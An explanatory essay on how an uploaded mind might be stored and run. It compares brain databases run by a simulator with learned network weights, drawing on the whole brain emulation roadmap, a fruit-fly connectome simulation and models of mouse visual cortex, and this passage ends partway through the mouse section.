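# How an uploaded mind would be represented: code, weights and readable maps of emulated brains

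## What code, weights and brain data are

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind from the brain into a computer. The version researchers have worked out in most detail is whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes scanning a particular brain finely enough to build a software model of it that should behave much as that brain would have.

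Nobody has come close to doing this with a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the field seventeen years after the roadmap and found meaningful progress only in small animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish. A human has about 86 billion neurons, compared with about 300 in the worm, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same survey.

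If an upload existed, it would be stored as files on a disk, and a program would have to run them. People may be tempted to picture the files as source code, which a programmer could open, read and edit, or as the weights of a neural network, billions of numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anybody can interpret. These pictures lead to very different expectations about what a person would find on opening the files, and judging them takes some knowledge of brains and software.

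### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, mostly through branching fibres called dendrites, and sends signals out along another fibre called the axon. The signal it sends is a spike, a brief jump in the voltage across the cell's membrane that travels down the axon. Spikes arise because the membrane contains ion channels, tiny pores that let charged atoms through, and many of these pores open and close in response to the voltage. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the classic equations for this process in 1952. Sandberg and Bostrom recount that computing a single spike from these equations took eight hours with a hand-cranked calculator at the time.

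An axon meets the next cell at a synapse. When a spike arrives, the synapse usually releases a chemical that either raises the receiving cell's voltage, making it more likely to spike, or lowers it, making it less likely to. Synapses differ in how strongly they change the voltage, and this strength is one of the most important quantities in a brain model. Sandberg and Bostrom use round figures of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections for a human brain, or ten thousand connections per neuron.

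Neuroscientists have long debated whether neurons carry information in how often they fire or in exactly when they fire. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom judged the evidence for exact timing incomplete. But they noted that people recognise what they see too quickly for the brain to average firing rates, so they thought it prudent for a model to track time in steps of about a millisecond or less.

Plasticity is lasting change in a brain's connections and cells caused by activity. In one well-studied form, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on which of its two cells fired first, and differences of under five milliseconds matter. Long-term memory depends on such changes. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation without any synaptic change would be "a severely confused mind", unable to form new memories. They count about 200 kinds of molecule involved in plasticity, although much of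 this chemistry may be redundant machinery for a few core functions. It is still unknown how much of this detail a model needs to include.

### Source code, compiled programs and weights

Source code is a set of instructions in a form that people can read and edit. A processor cannot execute it directly, so a program called a compiler typically translates it into machine code, the numerical instructions that the processor executes. The compiled program does what the source code specifies, but the translation usually drops the programmer's explanatory comments and most of the names that made the code intelligible. Someone who has only the compiled file can run it but may struggle to understand how it works.

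The *GNU General Public License version 3*, a widely used free-software licence, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" and object code as any other form. In practice, source code is the form a competent person would want to have before changing the program.

An artificial neural network consists of simple units with connections between them, and each connection has a number called its weight. Programmers write code, but weights are usually set by a training program that gives the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, defines weights as learned parameters that "overlay the model architecture to produce an output from a given input". It defines an AI model as the architecture,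 the parameters and the code that runs them. Asking whether something is code or weights is therefore slightly misleading even for an artificial network, which combines written code with learned numbers.

Training data is only partly comparable to source code, although weights are produced from data much as a compiled program is produced from its source. A writer at All Things Open, an open-source community site, initially equated the two but changed position because source code gives explicit instructions, while data shapes a model only through its patterns. The answers that accompany the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* add that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its training data, and often train the existing weights further instead.

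A brain is like a trained network in that nobody wrote it and there is no earlier, more readable version to recover. The genome is not such a version, because it doesn't record what a person has learned. But the likeness has limits. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* calls modern AI architectures "fundamentally different from brains" and compares them to glass crystals that imitate the sparkle of a diamond, though this comparison illustrates the claim more than it supports it. Sandberg and Bostrom write more specifically that most artificial networks descend from a 1943 model neuron that has no internal state except whether it is firing, and whose link to biology is "somewhat tenuous".

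Brain data begins as images from a scan. Software and human proofreaders trace the cells in them, with the aim of building a brain database. This is a stored list of the brain's parts, their properties and their connections, rather than a program or a bare grid of weights. Entries can be long, as in the existing Neocortical Microcircuit Database, whose data on neurons include 135 electrical parameters, 234 geometric ones and 51 genetic properties. Even a network of simplified spiking neurons would need a lot of storage. Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes per connection, four to record where the connection goes and four for quantities that change as the model runs, which comes to 8,000 terabytes for 10¹⁵ connections.

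### What a running model needs

Any model that runs forward in time, whether of a brain or the weather, needs four things. The *state* is the quantities that change from moment to moment, such as voltages. The *parameters* are the quantities that set how the state changes, such as connection strengths and firing thresholds. The *input* is whatever arrives from outside. The *update rule* is the equation or procedure that computes the next state from the present state, the parameters and the input.

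In a language model, the weights are the parameters, the code that runs the network supplies the update rule, a new message from a user is input, and the text so far can serve as the state. In a brain emulation, the equations for neurons and synapses would be the update rule, and most of the brain database would be parameters. A connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, is only part of an emulation because it supplies some of the parameters and no update rule. A perfect snapshot of every voltage in a brain would also be incomplete, because it would supply a state but not the parameters or update rule needed to compute the next one.

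Plasticity makes the line between state and parameters less firm than these definitions suggest. If learning changes the strength of a synapse, then that strength is a slowly changing part of the state. In simple models, modellers keep the two apart by using separate equations for firing and connection strengths, and by assuming that the strengths barely change during the firing. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this separation is hard to preserve in realistic models, because voltage, calcium levels and conductances all interact at the synapse. A language model can still be a useful product with its weights frozen, but freezing an emulated person's connection strengths would produce the amnesiac described above. The files for an upload would therefore also need the rules by which its parameters change.

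### Simulation and emulation

A model can act like a brain without working like one. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that mimics the outward results and "emulation" for one that mimics the internal causes at some suitable level of description. They borrow the distinction from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level workings of another machine.

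A footnote gives a stricter version. Let a system have a state x(t), and let I stand for its input. The system evolves by

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

and produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). Here f is the update rule with the parameters folded into it, and g turns the internal state into visible behaviour. Now take a second system with its own state X(t), its own dynamics F and its own output function G. It simulates the original if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if, in addition, F is the same as f, up to a relabelling of the states that loses nothing and that one could reverse. The matching outputs must come from matching internal dynamics and owe nothing to a cleverly chosen G. (The inequality printed in the footnote compares the states of the two systems, although the sentence around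 it speaks of outputs. The sentence is the better guide.)

Taken strictly, this definition would probably rule out brains. In a chaotic system, two copies that start in slightly different states end up in very different ones, so a copy with even a tiny error in its starting state won't track the original for long. Three connected neurons are enough to produce chaos, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain contains some. But they note that brains are noisy and that people think coherently despite the noise. They therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then be practically indistinguishable from one way the original might have developed.

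An emulation could meet the softer standard and still say something the original would not have said on that occasion, as long as it was something the original might have said. Checking this requires a different kind of test from comparing two transcripts line by line.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction but put more emphasis on the level of detail. They say an emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", so a claim to have emulated something is incomplete without that level. They treat accuracy separately, so a model can have the right kind of internal dynamics to count as an emulation and still be inaccurate.

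They give the example of a large language model trained on someone's diary. It could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but they class it as a simulation. A diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain, so if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up something plausible. They argue that an emulation would retrieve the actual memory trace or report that there was none. This is slightly oversimplified, because people confabulate, and a faithful emulation of a person who confabulates would do so too. The example does show that the model's answer and the emulation's would have different causes, even if the words were the same.

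### One small memory in three forms

A system small enough to check by hand makes these distinctions easier to hold on to. Take two units of the 1943 type, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts devised. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). At every step it adds up its weighted inputs and turns on if the sum reaches a threshold. Written as a rule:

x₁(t+1) = 1 if I₁ + 2x₁(t) − 2x₂(t) ≥ 1, otherwise 0

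x₂(t+1) = 1 if I₂ + 2x₂(t) − 2x₁(t) ≥ 1, otherwise 0

Each unit excites itself and inhibits the other. A programmer could type this in as two lines of source code.

The same system as a table of parts, the form that a brain database would take:

| Part | Kind | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | threshold unit | threshold 1 |
| Unit 2 | threshold unit | threshold 1 |
| Connection 1 → 1 | excitatory | +2 |
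| Connection 2 → 2 | excitatory | +2 |
| Connection 1 → 2 | inhibitory | −2 |
| Connection 2 → 1 | inhibitory | −2 |

And as a weight matrix, with a row for each receiving unit and a column for each sending unit:

| | from 1 | from 2 |
|---|---|---|
| to 1 | 2 | −2 |
| to 2 | −2 | 2 |

The written version puts the update rule and the parameters on the same line. The table and the matrix contain only parameters, so running either one requires a program that adds up the inputs and compares the sum with the threshold. The matrix also lacks the thresholds, which the program needs. None of the three includes the current state, so anyone copying the system partway through a run would have to save that separately.

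With that instruction in place, all three forms produce exactly the same behaviour by the same steps, so each is an emulation of the others under the footnote's definition, which depends on the dynamics and not on the file format. It is also easy to build a machine that only simulates the two units. The machine records every input it receives and, whenever somebody asks for an output, works through the whole recording from the known starting state to calculate what the units would be doing by now. Its answers would always be right, but the footnote excludes it as an emulation because its state is a growing list of inputs, its update rule only adds the new input to the list, and the output function does all the calculation.

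The pair starts with unit 1 on and unit 2 off, written (1,0). With no input, it stays there indefinitely. Unit 2 then gets an input of 3 for two steps. At the first step, unit 2 receives 3 − 2 = 1, just enough to turn on, while unit 1 still keeps itself on, so the state is (1,1). At the second step, inhibition from unit 2 cancels unit 1's self-excitation, so unit 1 turns off and the state becomes (0,1). The pair stays at (0,1) after the input stops. Giving unit 1 the same input for two steps flips the pair back.

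Someone who watched this for a while might summarize it as *it remembers the last input*. That sentence is a readable account, which is a description of a system short and clear enough for a person to understand and use. It is much easier to understand than the matrix, and it is correct for every run with two-step inputs.

It is also wrong. Start again from (1,0) and give unit 2 the same input for one step only:

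| Time | Input to unit 2 (long) | State | Input to unit 2 (short) | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | (1,0) | 3 | (1,0) |
| 1 | 3 | (1,1) | 0 | (1,1) |
| 2 | 0 | (0,1) | 0 | (0,0) |
| 3 | 0 | (0,1) | 0 | (0,0) |

The short input turns unit 2 on while unit 1 is still on, which puts the pair in state (1,1). Each unit's inhibition then cancels the other's self-excitation, so both switch off, and the pair loses the old memory without storing a new one. A stronger pulse doesn't help, because any one-step input of 3 or more to unit 2 has the same result. A weaker input, such as 2, has no effect and leaves the pair at (1,0).

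The account also fails if somebody alters the parts. If the two self-connections are cut, (1,0) decays to (0,0) at the next step. If the two inhibitory connections are cut instead, an input to unit 2 leaves both units on permanently, with no record of which input came last. The sentence gives a reader no reason to expect either result. A readable account is *faithful* if it correctly predicts what a system does, including after somebody changes its parts, and this one is faithful only over a narrow range.

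To correct the sentence, we would have to add how strong the input is, how long it lasts, which state the pair starts in and what happens when both units receive input at once, which would make it longer and less clear than the two-line rule. That is no loss for a system this small, because anybody can read the rule. With 10¹⁵ connections nobody could, and Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that someone might know all of a brain's components and interactions without seeing how they give rise to intelligence. We therefore need to ask both what an uploaded mind's files would contain and what a person could accurately read from them. Answering one question may do little to answer the other.

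## The view that an upload is a brain database run by a simulator

In the most fully worked-out proposal, an upload's files would hold a database of one person's brain and a much smaller program, the simulator, that repeatedly calculates what each part of the brain does next. Sandberg and Bostrom base their roadmap on this picture, and they give its attraction in a heading, "Little need for whole-system understanding".

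Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that the makers of an emulation need the relevant low-level facts about a brain and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment, but don't need to know why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. Their example is coherent oscillations, in which groups of neurons fire in a shared rhythm. If the brain uses these rhythms to bind concepts together, and the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their networks, then a correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythms even if its makers didn't know about them.

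Software emulators of old computers already work like this. Whoever writes one has to reproduce what the processor and memory do with stored bits, but can ignore the currents inside the chips and needn't understand the programs it will run.

The hypothesis is a bit weaker than the heading suggests, because Sandberg and Bostrom accept that building an emulation requires some functional understanding. Somebody has to decide which data matter and recognise whether the finished model is behaving properly. They expect the builders to know a lot about ion channels and synapses but rather little about how these produce thought.

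### Eleven levels of detail

At a 2007 workshop in Oxford that preceded the roadmap, the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed a scale of how low-level an emulation could be. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it and estimated how much storage a human brain would take at most of the levels.

| Level | What the model represents | Storage for a human brain (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information and reasoning, as in classic AI | unknown |
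| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions as working units, with the links between them | 0.00003 |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual neurons, their spikes and changing synapses | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ |
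| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10⁷ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 10⁸ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where the complexes sit in the cell | 10⁹ |
| 10. Single molecules | Position and motion of every molecule | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | unknown |

Levels further down the table require less understanding of the mind but more data. A level 1 file might be short and even readable, but somebody would first have to work out what the person believes and how they reason. At level 10 the entries are simple. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 31 bytes per molecule for its type, position, velocity and one further state, and the mechanics that govern it are well understood. There are about 10²⁵ molecules, though, so nobody could collect the entries or run the emulation.

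Processing requirements grow faster than storage in the middle of the table. Going from level 4 to level 5 makes the file only a quarter larger, but the roadmap's estimate of the processing needed to run it in real time rises from 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations per second.

An informal poll at the workshop put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about less detailed models, and two thought that a first emulation might need elements from levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought that level 4 was the least detailed level that could capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals contribute. An informal poll of people who had come to discuss brain emulation is weak evidence. Zanichelli and colleagues list the necessary level of detail among the field's central unresolved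 problems and call it a strictly empirical question.

### Why some level might be enough

The proposal only works if a brain has scale separation, which means that its large-scale behaviour can be predicted without modelling the smaller parts in detail. Lasers have this property, so a physicist can calculate how the modes of the light grow and decay without following each atom. Computers have it too, since the logic of a program doesn't depend on exactly how current flows through each transistor. A turbulent fluid lacks it, because small eddies keep altering large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom state that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain resembles such a fluid at every scale.

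There is a decent general reason to hope that the brain resembles the computer. A brain has to turn signals from the senses into commands to muscles, and it does this in warm tissue where molecules constantly jostle one another. If thinking depended on the exact position of each molecule, this jostling would disrupt it. Natural selection should therefore favour signals that survive the noise and are carried by relatively few quantities, mostly unaffected by the rest of the cell's chemistry, which are the quantities a database would need.

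This argument works well against the need for level 10, but it gets weaker further up the table. Evolved signals need not be tidy, and anything that reliably affects behaviour can become part of the mechanism. The roadmap gives many examples. Dopamine released at one synapse may be detectable 20 micrometres away, so it can reach synapses that have no wired connection to the first. Strengthening one synapse can make its neighbours easier to strengthen for ten minutes. In *C. elegans*, researchers found protons acting as a signal in the muscles that control defecation. More than 200 substances are known to modulate neurons. "Few" might therefore mean several hundred kinds of quantity, which is far fewer than the number of molecules but far more than one number per synapse.

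Evidence from single neurons is mixed. In 2004 Eugene Izhikevich compared mathematical models of spiking neurons by how many of the firing patterns seen in biology they could reproduce. By his count, the Hodgkin–Huxley equations reproduced 19, using 1,200 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. His own model, which has only two changing variables, reproduced 21 using 13 operations. So a model can leave out at least some channel-level detail and still produce the right kinds of spikes. But his comparison left out dendrites, and parts of a dendritic tree can combine their inputs in complicated ways, somewhat like a small network inside the cell. A model that treats the whole neuron as a single point would miss this.

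Sandberg and Bostrom also mention an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. They take this as a reason to doubt that the smallest parts can be ignored. The result seems to be a bigger problem for levels 2 and 3, which average over groups of neurons, than for level 4, which has an entry for each neuron.

Besides scale separation, the roadmap assumes that a computer can calculate the brain activity relevant to behaviour, that the smallest parts in the model are understood well enough to imitate, that a practical computer can run them all, and that most of the body can be left out. Copying behaviour doesn't require a theory of consciousness, but the further claim that the emulation would have experiences does require that different physical materials can support the same mental states.

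### What one neuron's entry would hold

The storage estimates look abstract until they are divided by the number of neurons. Using the roadmap's round figure of 10¹¹ neurons, the entries at the three favoured levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | Entry for a neuron | Entry for a synapse | Total per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | How it fires, and its current firing state | Address of the connected cell, strength, and short-term changes from recent use | 80 kilobytes |
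| 5 | The above, plus its shape, cut into about 10,000 compartments, each with its neighbours, ion channels, currents and voltage | A compartment with a strength and a transmitter type added | 100 kilobytes |
| 6 | The above, in ten times as many compartments, each with concentrations of about 100 substances | The above, plus the chemistry on either side of the gap | 10 megabytes |

The level 5 total is probably too low, because it allows ten one-byte state variables per compartment but no space for the list of neighbours or the fixed properties. The roadmap says elsewhere that every compartment has to store both. Sandberg and Bostrom describe all these figures as quite debatable order-of-magnitude estimates.

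A synapse at level 4 might be stored as a line like this, with invented values: *from neuron 20,417,733,608; to neuron 61,950,284,117; strength 0.62; depression 0.15; facilitation 0.04*. The last two numbers record how recent use has temporarily weakened or strengthened the connection. A person can understand every item on the line without knowing whether the synapse helps its owner remember a face or keep their balance.

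### A fly brain that runs

A simple version of this proposal already exists for the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated a connectome of the adult fly brain, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses, using the leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest neuron models available. In this model, a neuron adds up its inputs, its voltage leaks back towards a resting value, and it fires when the voltage reaches a threshold.

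Three lines do nearly all the work:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ, whenever neuron j fires

Here vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i and gᵢ is the input it has recently received. The first line moves the voltage towards its resting value plus the current input, at a speed set by T. The second makes the input fade, at a speed set by τ. The third adds new input 1.8 milliseconds after neuron j spikes. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, and its voltage returns to the resting value of −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

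Every neuron has the same threshold, the same resting voltage and the same time constants. The only thing that differs from one to the next is its connections. The strength of a connection is

wⱼᵢ = ± (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

with a plus sign if neuron j is excitatory and a minus sign if it is inhibitory. Software had already estimated which transmitter each synapse uses from the microscope images, and Shiu and colleagues gave a neuron the minus sign if most of its output sites appeared to use one of two inhibitory transmitters. They took the other constants from earlier work on flies and tuned only the 0.275. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a newsletter article about fly simulations, files this under "YOLO sims", which is fair.

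The effect of one spike can be calculated by hand. The paper sets T to 20 milliseconds and τ to 5 milliseconds. Suppose a neuron with 100 excitatory synapses onto a resting target fires once. The target's input g jumps by 27.5 millivolts but fades before the slower voltage can catch up, so the voltage peaks about nine milliseconds later at only 4.3 millivolts above rest. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so the target doesn't fire. Two such neurons firing together would make it fire, as would a single neuron with about 162 synapses. The whole simulation repeats calculations like this one for all 127,400 neurons.

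In the feeding tests, Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire and watched MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis. MN9 fired, but this is weak evidence on its own because they had chosen the 0.275 to make MN9 respond strongly to sugar. A better test was to shuffle the connection strengths at random while keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak ones. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real connectome, but in only 1 of 100 runs with shuffled ones. The equations were the same in every run, so the difference must have come from the data.

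Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and eight activated MN9 when stimulated. The model did worse at identifying which neurons the behaviour requires, finding three of the five known ones by the paper's main criterion.

The model also correctly predicted an effect that nobody had tested. Researchers had suggested that one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e after a receptor they carry, help attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but too weakly to block the response to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate the neurons in living flies. The flies extended their proboscises less often to weak sugar water but still responded to a strong solution.

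The grooming test used a separate circuit. Flies clean their antennae when certain touch-sensitive neurons fire. Two groups of these neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that helps trigger the cleaning. JO-CE makes 103 synapses onto aBN1 and JO-F makes 78. The model predicted that only JO-CE would strongly excite aBN1, and recordings from flies matched this prediction, though someone looking only at the synapse counts would probably expect both groups to excite it. In the model, JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, which would explain the difference, but this explanation hasn't yet been tested by experiment.

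Some of the model's failures come from its simplifications. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a resting neuron does nothing. The model therefore missed a cell type called Phantom, which seems to work by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits another. It also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which may depend on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. When Shiu and colleagues changed the transmitter rule so that glutamate excites neurons instead of inhibiting them, bitter taste no longer had any inhibitory effect in the model.

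### What 91% and 95% measure

People often quote the accuracy of this model as 91%, or sometimes 95%. The 91% is the share of 164 specific predictions that agreed with experiments. Most of these predictions answer yes-or-no questions about the two circuits, such as whether activating a given cell type makes the proboscis move. Neither figure is the share of a fly's behaviour or brain activity that the model gets right.

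A large part of the 164 comes from a single screen of 106 cell types in the feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of them would activate MN9, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and 4 did. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106, or 95%, but only 14 of the types moved the proboscis, so predicting "no" every time would have been 87% accurate. Without the screen, Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84%. In the screen, the model found 10 of the 14 real effects, which is more impressive than either headline figure because predicting "no" every time would have found none.

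In the paper, the 95% figure measures how little the results depend on the exact value of the tuned constant. When Shiu and colleagues raised that constant by 30%, the altered model gave the same answer as the original on 95% of the 164 questions. The altered model's answers matched the experiments 88% of the time.

In all of these tests, the connectome came from one fly and the experiments used others. This works because, as Mineault points out, fly brains vary little from one fly to another, and their wiring determines much of what the mammalian cortex has to learn. The roadmap distinguishes an emulation that behaves like a typical member of the species from one that keeps most of the memories and skills of the scanned individual. An upload would have to be the second kind. The fly model doesn't learn at all, and most of its neurons stay silent during a test. It is good evidence that a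 database and a few general rules can reproduce real circuits, but almost no evidence that they can preserve an individual. The Allen Institute in Seattle reported estimates in May 2026 that a full emulation of even the fly may be three to eight years away.

### How big the file would be

The fly's database is small. Even listing all 50 million synapses separately, with four bytes each for the sending and receiving neurons, would take 400 megabytes.

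For mammals, a brain scan takes up far more storage than the model built from it. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a Wellcome Trust estimate that images of a whole mouse brain would occupy about 500 petabytes. He also gives a range of 1 to 100 kilobytes for a fairly simple model neuron. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so a running model would need between 70 gigabytes and 7 terabytes. The images would be at least 70,000 times larger.

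Nearly all of that shrinkage comes from discarding shape. The images record every fold of membrane in the brain, but a level 4 model only requires data on which cells a synapse joins and how it behaves. If a discarded detail later proved important, nobody could recover it from the database, which is a good reason to keep the images, or even the brain slices, which some scanning methods would allow people to store and rescan.

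A human estimate takes only a few steps. Numbering 86 billion neurons requires 37 bits, because 36 bits provide only about 69 billion different numbers. (The roadmap's four bytes, or 32 bits, would run out at 4.3 billion, so its addresses would need some kind of shorthand.) If the synapses are filed under the neuron that sends the signal, each one needs only the address of the receiver. Allow another 5 bits for strength, enough for 32 different values, and assume 10¹⁴ synapses:

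10¹⁴ × (37 + 5) bits = 4.2 × 10¹⁵ bits = 525 terabytes

The number of synapses is the least certain figure in this estimate. Schons describes 600 synapses per neuron as five to ten times too few for a human brain, which implies roughly 2.6 to 5.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses in total and a file of about 1,350 to 2,700 terabytes. The roadmap's figure of 10¹⁵ synapses would increase the file to 5,250 terabytes. The 5 bits for strength are also an assumption, but this matters less because doubling them would add only 12% to the file.

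The 525 terabytes hold only a list of connections, without thresholds, transmission delays, the neurons' current activity or any way for the person to learn. Adding detail about neurons would take relatively little storage. The microcircuit database described earlier has 420 properties for a neuron, and storing all of them at four bytes each for 86 billion neurons would take about 145 terabytes. Detail about synapses takes far more, because every extra byte per synapse adds 100 terabytes. Five one-byte variables to handle short-term changes and learning would nearly double the file. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that a handful of such variables would cover most observed plasticity, though the full chemistry might still matter.

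Some important parts would add little to the size of the database. The spinal cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, but it holds some of the learned control of the body. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulated brain attached to a generic cord might spend months of subjective time relearning how to move.

The size of the file is not much of an obstacle, because a petabyte or so of storage is ordinary for a data centre. Finding the right values to put in the file is a far harder problem.

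### The person in the data

A model on this scale need not contain a person's mind. In 2005 Izhikevich ran a simulation with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors, although one simulated second took 50 days. To avoid storing the connections, the program generated each one from a rule whenever it was needed, then discarded it. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, at a resolution about a million times too coarse to show the width of a single cell.

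Both models had as many neurons as a human brain, but neither could have held anyone's memories. A short rule can produce a plausible generic brain, but not the particular connections formed over one person's life. Somebody would have to measure and record those. In this view, the person would be in that recorded data, and the simulator would be the same for everyone.

The simulator could also be short. In the fly model, it has three equations and about ten constants. A human version would be longer, with rules for many kinds of ion channel, for plasticity and for chemicals that spread between cells, as well as a simulated body and surroundings. But its length would depend on how many *kinds* of part a brain has, while the length of the database depends on how many parts there are. Everything specific to the person would be in the database, so someone who read only the simulator would learn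 about neurons in general.

Such a database would resemble a compiled program in that a machine could run it but people would struggle to say how it worked. Unlike a compiled program, which consists largely of instructions, the database would contain only descriptions of parts, and the simulator would hold the instructions. Each entry would also correspond to something that once physically existed, so a reader could at least find out which cell a number belonged to. The database would probably also tolerate changes to its numbers better. Shiu and colleagues could make every connection in their simulated fly brain 30% stronger and still get mostly the same answers, whereas few compiled programs would still work after a 30% change to all of their numbers.

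The biggest difference is that a brain has no source code, so anyone altering the emulation would have to edit the database itself. Under the free-software definition quoted earlier, source code is the preferred form for making modifications, so the database would count as source code even though nobody could read it as such.

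## The view that an upload is a set of learned weights

An alternative to building a brain database is to record a brain's activity or its owner's behavior, train an artificial neural network until it does the same, and keep the weights. Supporters of this proposal would avoid nearly all the work of measuring every synapse and finding out how each kind of cell behaves. The files would look like those of any AI model, with a modest amount of code and a very long list of numbers, none of which would stand for a particular synapse.

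### Lo-fi uploading

At a 2023 workshop on whole brain emulation, one group worked on this idea under the name "lo-fi uploading". A member explained the reasoning in an online comment on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, an essay by the AI safety writer Byrnes (2023). Byrnes doubts that anybody could emulate a brain without first understanding how it works. The commenter agreed that modelling all the low-level neuroscience would be far too complex and expensive, but concluded that people should instead train a network directly on what the brain does.

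The technique is *distillation*, training a network to reproduce the outputs of another system. The commenter argued that enough examples of a system's inputs and outputs will indirectly encode the structure that produced the outputs, so a network trained on the examples can recover some of that structure. On this account, people have already partly distilled human vision by training networks on pictures and people's written descriptions of them.

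For a mouse, the plan has two stages. In the first, cameras and other sensors on the walls and on the mouse record what the mouse sees and does. Engineers build a virtual copy of the laboratory and of the mouse's body, then train a network to control the virtual body until it behaves like the real mouse. The virtual world has to be differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the virtual mouse's movements. The training program uses that calculation to choose which weights to adjust. In the second stage, a second network, called a hypernetwork, learns to predict the first network's weights from a scan of the mouse's brain.

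The second stage matters most for uploading people, because few people have recordings of their entire lives. According to Foresight Institute's *Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads* (2023), a short summary of the project, the group wanted to capture a mouse's entire lifetime on video and audio. But if the hypernetwork learned from many mice that had been both recorded and scanned, a scan alone might eventually be enough to produce the weights for a new animal.

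This was a workshop proposal rather than an experiment, and the group assumed that a sufficiently good AI model exists, which leaves a good part of the problem unsolved. The commenter said the plan does not strictly require neuroscience, but admitted that neuroscience would help people choose the network's design, and that a good choice is key to keeping training affordable.

### A network fitted to the mouse's visual cortex

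So far, this kind of training has worked best on a much smaller target than a whole mouse. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network to predict how individual neurons in the visual cortex respond to video. Mice watched the videos with their heads held still, while a microscope recorded flashes of fluorescence that indicate when neurons are active. The training program adjusted the network's weights to make this sum as small as possible:

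Σ (r̂ − r log r̂)

Here r is the recorded activity of one neuron at one moment, r̂ is the network's prediction, and the sum runs over all the neurons and moments. Each term is smallest when r̂ equals r. The formula depends only on the recorded neurons' actual and predicted activity, so two networks with completely different internal structures get the same score if their predictions match.

The network has four parts. One works out what the mouse can see from the position of its eyes, and another takes account of how fast it is running and how wide its pupils are. The core, which is the largest part, turns the video into a set of features. Finally, a readout predicts the activity of neuron i from

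wᵢ₁h₁ + wᵢ₂h₂ + … + wᵢ₅₁₂h₅₁₂

where the h's are the core's features at the spot in the picture that the neuron responds to, and the w's are the neuron's own weights. Two more numbers give the location of the spot, so the model describes each neuron with 514 numbers.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice, using more than 900 minutes of video in total. They then froze it and fitted the other three parts to four new mice. They scored the models by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the correlation a perfect model could reach given the noise in the recordings. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse brought the median score above 0.65, while networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

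The model also worked on kinds of image absent from its training, such as drifting striped patches and flashing dots. Many neurons in visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference, the model's predicted angle was typically within 4° of the angle measured in the mouse.

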